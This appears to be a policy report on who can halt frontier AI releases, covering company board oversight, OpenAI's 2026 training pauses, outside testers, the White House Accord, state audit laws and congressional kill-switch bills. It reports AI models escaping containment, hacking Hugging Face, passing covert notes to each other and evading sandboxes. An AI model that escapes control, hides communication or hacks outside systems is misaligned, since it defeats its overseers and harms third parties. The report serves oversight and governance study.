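The last three columns below are individual criteria within governance.

| Developer | Overall | Risk governance | Board oversight of risk | Oversight body beyond the board | Function that challenges management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 25% |
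| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less |

The median company scored 18% overall and 20% on governance. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. Companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to set up a risk committee or give an auditor a direct line to the board, so low marks for governance are harder to excuse than low marks for, say, measuring the risk that a model escapes human control.

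None of the 12 companies scored above 50% for its promise to stop development if it could not make its safeguards work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all scored 50%, though xAI said it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit.

The marks rate companies' written policies, even where their practice is better or worse. OpenAI's 90% for board oversight reflects a clearly written power, whether or not the board would use it. Anthropic's marks are out of date because they are for the policy it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company among the 12, with its framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every mark, so readers can check them. The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard borrowed from much older industries, so the differences between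 companies are probably more informative than the totals.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. Late that year Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then acknowledged that some of it had used an early version.

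OpenAI's directors apparently learned of the breach by chance. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a corridor and asked about it after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. Around the same time, according to Hagey, Sam Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

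The India test was small, and there is no public evidence that it hurt anyone. But although the joint board had the power of approval, the strongest of the formal powers, Microsoft could still go ahead without it because the model was already on its own servers. A technical lock would probably have worked better than a rule, because if Microsoft's servers had needed a key held by the safety board to run a new model, skipping the review would have taken deliberate effort. The episode also shows how much OpenAI's directors relied on a single employee who happened to speak up.

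### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this but gave staff and investors almost no evidence for this claim. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had chaired the board, resigned in protest. Within three days Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to both men and any colleagues who wanted to follow.

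More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back by 22 November, and of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

The directors lost because the staff could leave and take most of OpenAI's value with them. Employees also had money at stake, as the company had been arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The board had asked them to accept the loss of a popular chief executive without telling them what he had done. Many of them could reasonably have thought that the board was destroying the company for no good reason, so it would be unfair to conclude that they opposed safety oversight.

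The directors weren't trying to stop a release, so the episode doesn't prove that no board can. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority and that its reasons did not include product safety or the pace of development. In The Economist that May, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another departed director, drew the broader lesson that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but they were also among the very few people who had tried to make self-governance work.

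A board may find it easier to halt a release than to fire the chief executive, because it would be asking its staff to accept far less. Fewer employees would resign over a one-month delay to one model, and Microsoft or any other rival would find it harder to recruit them. In 2023 OpenAI's directors relied on their power to fire the chief executive.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that no employee knew about. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided one by one which runs could resume.

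The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had also suspended staff access to a model built for very long tasks. The model had passed the tests meant to precede internal use, but once staff used it, it failed in new ways that those tests had not caught.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in August. On August 7, it said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking skills in its upcoming Astra model and would slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Forlini said this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. Many experiments involving Astra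 also stayed on hold until they could meet tougher security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's statement about the pause uses only "we" and mentions neither the Foundation nor the Safety and Security Committee. By that account, the company's management ordered the pause, wrote the conditions for restarting the work and judged whether each experiment met them. The committee could presumably have demanded a longer halt, but nobody outside OpenAI had to agree before training resumed.

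The August pause is still decent evidence that a written policy can restrain the company that wrote it. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development of a Critical model, and OpenAI slowed down while it built them. Monitoring alone now adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI reported significant delays to its research. But OpenAI kept working on products for customers, and Astra reached its first customers barely two weeks after the announcement.

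OpenAI also gave some staff a duty to stop work. If a monitor flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, without having to consult a committee or the chief executive first.

The arrangement was tested on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, said that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. That is far longer than the August rule seems to allow. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped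 containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed, so people who knew something was wrong and had the authority to stop the model had no working tool to do so.

The pause that followed, until 1 October, was OpenAI's second in three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted. OpenAI investigated the cause and added two independent barriers to the internet before resuming. Published accounts again attribute both decisions to the company. OpenAI later had its strongest models attack the new defences. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reported that the models had found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The test was serious, and the company deserves credit for publishing unflattering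 results, but it chose the attackers, the targets and the standard for passing.

In November OpenAI set out a more regular procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model moves through three stages, and a safety review must assess the model and its safeguards before each move. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
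|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in environments cut off from the internet | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's alignment, filters for dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI describes the move to the second stage as a major change in risk. A previously isolated model gains access to the internet, staff messages on Slack, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure. A review at this point improves on a system that focuses on public launches.

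OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include a way to stop it. For frontier models in research, output also stops if the Control Room breaks down. This deals with the mechanical failure of September, but it doesn't settle who may give the order when executives would rather continue. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee supervises. The pauses of 2026 are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's managers can stop its models, but little evidence about whether anyone else can overrule them.

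### What a working veto requires

A committee can't object to a plan it hasn't heard of. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings and receive what its directors receive should prevent a repeat of the India case, if management tells the directors. It would be safer for the committee to see test results directly and question the staff who produced them. Employees also need a way to reach the committee without going through their managers, so that it doesn't have to rely on chance conversations.

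The committee also needs to hear about a model early enough to act. Companies announce launch dates, sign customers and reserve computing power, and each step makes it harder to refuse a release. Even a right of approval helps only if it applies at the right time. A committee that first reviews a model shortly before its public launch has missed the weeks in which staff gave the model access to the company's code. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was better timed because it came before the company's own staff could use the model, although one day is very little time to find a subtle fault.

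A separate board may still not be independent. When OpenAI restructured, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The agreement with California required only one more director besides Kolter to serve solely on the Foundation's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. The Foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, so if stopping a release hurt the company, it would also shrink the Foundation's budget. The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore this financial interest, and they may well try, but it is difficult to check whether they have succeeded.

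The people who prepare the evidence also need some independence. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, a committee of part-time directors can't run its own tests of a frontier model. If the analysts report to executives who want to launch, the committee will tend to share those executives' view. Outside auditors could offer a second opinion if the company gives them enough access.

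Finally, a veto has to survive the anger it causes. The 2025 conditions protect OpenAI's committee from investors fairly well, since shareholders can't appoint directors and directors aren't allowed to put returns above safety. But the conditions don't stop several hundred employees from leaving for a competitor, which is how the board lost in 2023. A committee could reduce that danger by publishing its criteria in advance, giving reasons when it refuses and limiting each refusal to one model. A law that bound every developer would reduce it further, because employees who left over a delayed release would face the same rule at their next job.

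## Can outside testers and auditors hold up a release?

A safety committee that doubts its executives' evidence can ask someone outside the company for a second opinion. Testers examine the model, for instance by trying to get it to break into a network, while auditors check whether the company ran the tests and maintained the safeguards it promised. Neither usually has any say over the launch. How much they can achieve depends on who picks them, what access they get, how long they have, what they may publish, and whether a bad finding delays the release.

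Test results depend on how much access the testers have. A tester who can only send questions to the finished product may see it refuse, and learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Testers therefore often ask for a version trained without refusals, the model's written reasoning and the company's own test results. They also need time, because a model rarely shows its full ability until someone has built suitable tools around it, so a hurried test is more likely to understate a danger than to overstate it.

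### The American and British institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute is part of the UK's science ministry. Taxpayers fund both, so a developer can't threaten to withhold a fee. But the testing is voluntary, and the developer decides when to hand over a model and in what form.

In autumn 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They looked at biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards, and their report acknowledged limited time and resources. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases using techniques that were already public. This weakness probably didn't justify holding the model back, since other companies' models shared it. But Anthropic released the model on 22 October,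 four weeks before the institutes published their findings, so outsiders couldn't read the evidence and argue about it before the release.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser for its user, went better. OpenAI gave CAISI early access in July 2025, which helped its testers understand the design, and they then attacked the released version. They found two security flaws that, combined with another trick, could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. A quick fix can be as good as a delay when the product runs on the developer's own servers, but it would help much less with an open-weight model.

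In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 before the British institute could properly test the model's final safeguards. A tester whose approval was required could have asked for another week.

The US government has since designed a more regular process. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which provides for classified benchmarks of AI models. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes the framework that followed, which officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. Companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. The framework also includes a classified threshold.

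Nolan (2026) noted in a Fortune newsletter that the White House would not publish the framework. In a coalition letter in September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked it to, arguing that Congress needed the text to write its own rules and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. Officials have a decent reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do well on them and an enemy could learn what worries the government. That reason doesn't justify keeping secret how long testers have or what happens when a model does badly.

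A 30-day window also opens too late to catch a problem with internal deployment. If the window had applied to the announcement of Mythos Preview, it would have opened when Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for 12 days.

### METR at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It therefore depends on developers mostly for access.

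METR has sometimes had to trade freedom to publish for better information. OpenAI gave METR unusually sensitive details about GPT-5 and its training for METR's August 2025 report on the model. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, a condition that METR disclosed to its readers. Readers can't tell whether a company with that power has used it only to remove trade secrets, which is reasonable, or also to remove embarrassing findings.

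In 2026 OpenAI gave two researchers, one each from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, three weeks and deep access to test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Outsiders rarely examine such a system, because customers never use it and testing the public product would not reveal how well it works. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published on 22 October, described gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

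Security researchers normally give a company time to repair a flaw before they disclose it, so a three-month delay isn't suspicious. But OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during those three months. Its managers could weigh the findings as soon as they had them, while the public learned of them seven weeks after the launch. Outside testers also rely on particular employees to arrange their work, and OpenAI has dismissed the employee who was METR's contact.

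### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord followed several incidents in which models being tested had entered other companies' systems. One of these, the break-in at Hugging Face, prompted an outside audit.

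webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
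2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The third layer is new for most of these companies. It covers training as well as launch, which is a real gain because much can go wrong before a model has customers. But a control works "as intended" if it does what the company meant it to do, so an auditor could approve a weak control that works perfectly. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or delay a release until the auditor finishes. The findings go to the board committee, and at Meta, for example, Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide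 who sits on the board.

The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

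The January standards apply to the companies' own controls, not to auditors, and each company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will check. Stan also points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline and release several models before anyone outside had completed an assessment.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Customers could easily mistake the favourable report for a general endorsement. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on who may do the work would probably bring her business,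 but her reading of the text is right.

A company that breaks its promises faces no automatic consequences. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". When he named the agencies that would pursue people who misuse AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

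The task force's leaders have since used sterner language, telling AI companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the warning was mainly about reporting incidents promptly, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week. It has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

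The companies may be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. All six would like to stay on good terms with this administration, which in June forced Anthropic to withdraw a model within hours. A company that openly refused to hire an auditor would be taking a risk, but the consequences would depend on the mood of a few officials. A company they favoured could perhaps ignore an adverse audit without being penalised.

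### The Illinois audit duty

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which makes it the only state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but the law firm Latham & Watkins reads this as requiring only a stated policy, not an audit.

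The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer must then hire a third party every year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise. AI auditors have until 2028 to agree on standards comparable to those accountants have built up over decades.

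SB 315 answers several of Desai's objections. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill shortly before it became law. The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part. An auditor under the White House Accord has no right to such material and would have to negotiate for access.

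The Illinois auditor's report must describe the developer's compliance "or lack thereof" (DLA Piper, 2026). According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted version within 30 days, and the state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the report. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Just 5,000 subscribers to OpenAI's $200-a-month plan pay the company $1 million each month, so the embarrassment of a bad report will probably matter more than the fine.

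Despite these advantages, an Illinois auditor can't hold up a release either. The audit is annual and mostly checks whether the developer has followed its own frontier safety framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between April and September 2026, and a yearly audit would have covered all three only after their release. A developer could also comply fully with a weak framework, and the low ratings from Stelling and colleagues suggest that its framework may be weak.

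The audit could still affect the next launch. If a developer knows that an outsider will read its unredacted records, it has a reason to keep proper ones, and its staff have a reason to object in writing. If an auditor finds that managers skipped a promised test, the attorney general gets evidence that would otherwise have stayed inside the company.

### When the developer picks and pays

Under both the accord and SB 315, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract, and other developers may be less willing to hire them. A ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this pressure, because the developer can still hire someone else. Unpaid testers face a similar threat, since the developer can exclude them from testing the next release.

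Outside auditing has failed badly in finance. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Andersen was a licensed firm in an established profession with detailed standards, so a state licence for AI auditors would not be enough by itself.

A licence is more useful if someone inspects the people who hold it. After Enron, Congress set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. An AI auditor who could lose the right to work for any developer would have a strong reason not to go easy on one of them. But few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those have worked for the developers. Strict licensing rules might leave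 no one to do the audits, but under loose rules a developer could choose the most lenient licensed firm.

Under pooled funding, every developer would pay into a common fund, and a public body would use it to assign and pay auditors, so developers would no longer choose their own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested something close to this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 factories and arranged for their auditors to be assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. They also had some readings rechecked and later added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report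 that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

This is the best evidence that the way auditors are hired affects what they report, though it may not carry over fully to AI. The researchers made several changes at once, so the whole effect can't be attributed to the pool. A chimney reading is also fairly simple to check, and the law sets a limit to compare it with. Two competent teams can reach different conclusions about whether a model is dangerous, so a lazy assessment may be hard to tell from an honest disagreement. A pool for AI audits would need its own repeat checks, which would require repeated access to the same model.

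Licences or a pool would not have helped the British institute with GPT-5.5, or helped METR, because neither organisation depends on a developer's fees. The most useful remedy for them is a legal right of access. That right would need to cover the version customers will get, with its final safeguards, and set a minimum time to examine it. The Illinois right to documents is a start, but it supports a yearly compliance audit and doesn't entitle anyone to test a model before launch.

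Developers can fairly object to guaranteed access because every outsider with access is another way for a model to escape or leak. A contractor was among the people who got into Mythos Preview without permission. Nolan describes a cybersecurity test in which Irregular, an outside testing company, mistakenly gave a Meta model access to the internet, and the model breached another company's systems. These cases are a reason to inspect testers and make them work inside secure facilities. They are a weaker reason to let developers choose the testers, since Meta's case involved an approved outside company.

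Even a well-paid tester with full access can't delay a release unless a rule connects its findings to the launch. The strongest rule would forbid release until the tester approved. That would let one cautious or overworked team block a useful model indefinitely, and giving several testers a veto would make this worse. A milder rule would give the tester a fixed period to do its work. The developer could then launch, but the tester could publish its main findings the same day and say if it had not been able to finish. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have released GPT-5.5 in April, but customers would have learned from the British institute on launch day that nobody outside OpenAI had properly tested the model's final safeguards.

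## What can governments require, delay or forbid?

Only a law could make every developer wait for outside tests before a launch. Laws on frontier AI differ mostly in how much power they give officials. The mildest require a developer to publish a safety plan. Stricter laws may also require it to report accidents, or to open its models and records to inspection. A licensing law would bar it from releasing a model until an official approved. Some laws also let officials withdraw a model that people are already using.

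American states have so far adopted only the milder measures on this scale. The European Union can order a recall but does not license models. Several proposals in Congress would let an official or a court suspend a model in an emergency, but Congress had not passed any of them by early December 2026.

### Plans and incident reports in the states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers of these models with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it launches, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death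 or serious injury.

The duty to follow the framework gives a developer's promises some legal force. If the framework rules out releasing a model without certain safeguards and the developer releases it without them, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. But the developer can weaken the framework first, as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly, counting a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models apparently hurt nobody when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the break-in as a loss of control.

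New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires faster reporting. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban out of the final law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill with a comparable ban, SB 1047, in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that, across the states, the strictest bills failed and the ones that became law mirror what the industry already does.

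No official could use SB 53 or RAISE to stop an imminent release, whatever the evidence. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would not give officials that power either. A developer could contest a fine in court, and by then the model would have been in use for months.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computation if it considers them equally dangerous. Developers must notify the Commission of these models, test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been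 able to enforce them since August 2026.

Developers don't need EU approval before launching a model. But the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and then request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. Although the law calls this a request, a developer that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

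In a real emergency, the Commission could probably do this immediately. Normally it must give the developer at least ten working days to respond, and it may first open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer binding commitments instead. The Act is vague about the evidence the Commission needs. To demand that a developer reduce a risk, it needs an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For a recall, the Act requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate, although a court would also expect it to be proportionate. The developer can appeal to the EU's courts in Luxembourg, but the measure stays in force during the appeal unless a judge suspends it.

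The power applies only within the EU. A developer could keep selling the model in America and using it there internally. A recall would also do little about open weights.

### How a US official stopped a model without a law for it

Congress has never passed a law that lets the government stop a dangerous AI model, so in June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, which normally govern goods and technical information that leave the country or pass to foreigners. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), his letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos or Fable. The law firm called this extension of export controls unprecedented. In practice, the order also kept Americans from using the models.

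Lutnick had to meet few procedural requirements to issue the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not made the order public. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Export law also exempts such decisions from most ordinary judicial review. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional claims, or argued that letting someone use a model on a server in America isn't an export. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, before any court settled these questions.

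A US official can apparently stop a release tomorrow, on evidence that nobody outside the government sees, and with little opportunity for the developer to appeal. Officials may not need an order, since OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when the administration asked. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the supposedly voluntary federal review of new models "amounts to a de facto licensing regime". That may overstate how consistently the review works, but informal licensing has the serious drawback of giving officials much of the power of a formal system without requiring them to meet a legal test or publish their reasons.

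### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it would require developers to publish safety information, report incidents and deal with independent verifiers, and it would protect whistleblowers. None of these duties would let an official stop a release. The draft would also give CAISI, the federal testing centre, a permanent basis in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

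In exchange, the draft would have suspended many state AI laws for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the suspension. Industry, civil society and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The proposal remained a draft, but its sponsors reworked the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and added an emergency power.

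Three current proposals would let someone stop a model:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| What must be shown | A present or impending catastrophic risk | That a serious incident has occurred | That mass harm is imminent |
| How long it lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No fixed limit | 45 days at first |
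| How the developer can contest it | Hearing at the Commerce Department; a court only later | Petition to the same Secretary, or an appeals court | In court, before the order |
| Highest fine | $10 million a day | $20 million a day | Left blank |
| Status in December 2026 | In committee | Introduced, not passed | Not introduced; Anthropic is revising it |

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees that day. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same week with a Republican co-sponsor. Both bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

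#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model's development, internal use or release when a "catastrophic risk" is "present or impending". The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Read literally, the power covers a present risk of a disaster that is still some way off. GPT-6 Astra might well have qualified, since OpenAI had found that the model could break into many well-protected systems. OpenAI would have replied that its safeguards made the remaining risk small.

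The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. If there is time, the developer gets a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued. Once it is issued, the developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct. The Secretary has up to 30 days to decide and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

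Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. A Secretary could therefore issue a provisional order, let it lapse after 45 days and never issue a final one. The developer would lose six weeks without being able to challenge the order on any other grounds. The June controls on Anthropic lasted less than half as long. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but one delay may be enough to punish a company that is racing its rivals.

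A final order is easier to contest. The Secretary must publish written reasons, possibly with redactions, and a federal court in Washington can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. That test favours the government, because judges ask whether the decision was reasonable, not whether they would have made it.

The bill would also make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill's text includes the president among those officials. An order like Lutnick's would then be unenforceable if it relied on such a risk, but he could still issue one that cited only foreign access.

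States would lose more. They could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The bill also appears to forbid states to require approval before a release, and it would not create a federal licence in its place.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep a working means of shutting their models down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Incidents would include a model resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* described the power more broadly, as covering any system judged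 capable of catastrophic harm.

The bill would therefore be more useful for recalling a model than for preventing its launch. A model that had only done alarmingly well on hacking tests would not qualify. The definition also excludes anything that happens within "structured testing", so it may not cover the best-known case for a kill switch law, in which models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. The government would argue that the test ended when the models escaped, but OpenAI might disagree.

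A developer could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail automatically. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

#### The draft from Anthropic

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a legal power to block dangerous models, one that went beyond "existing proposals in Congress". Anthropic then privately circulated a bill that looked rather different from that proposal, and Politico published it on 16 October. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, described a 37-page text with an empty findings section, no sponsor and no mention of Anthropic. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the bill came from Anthropic.

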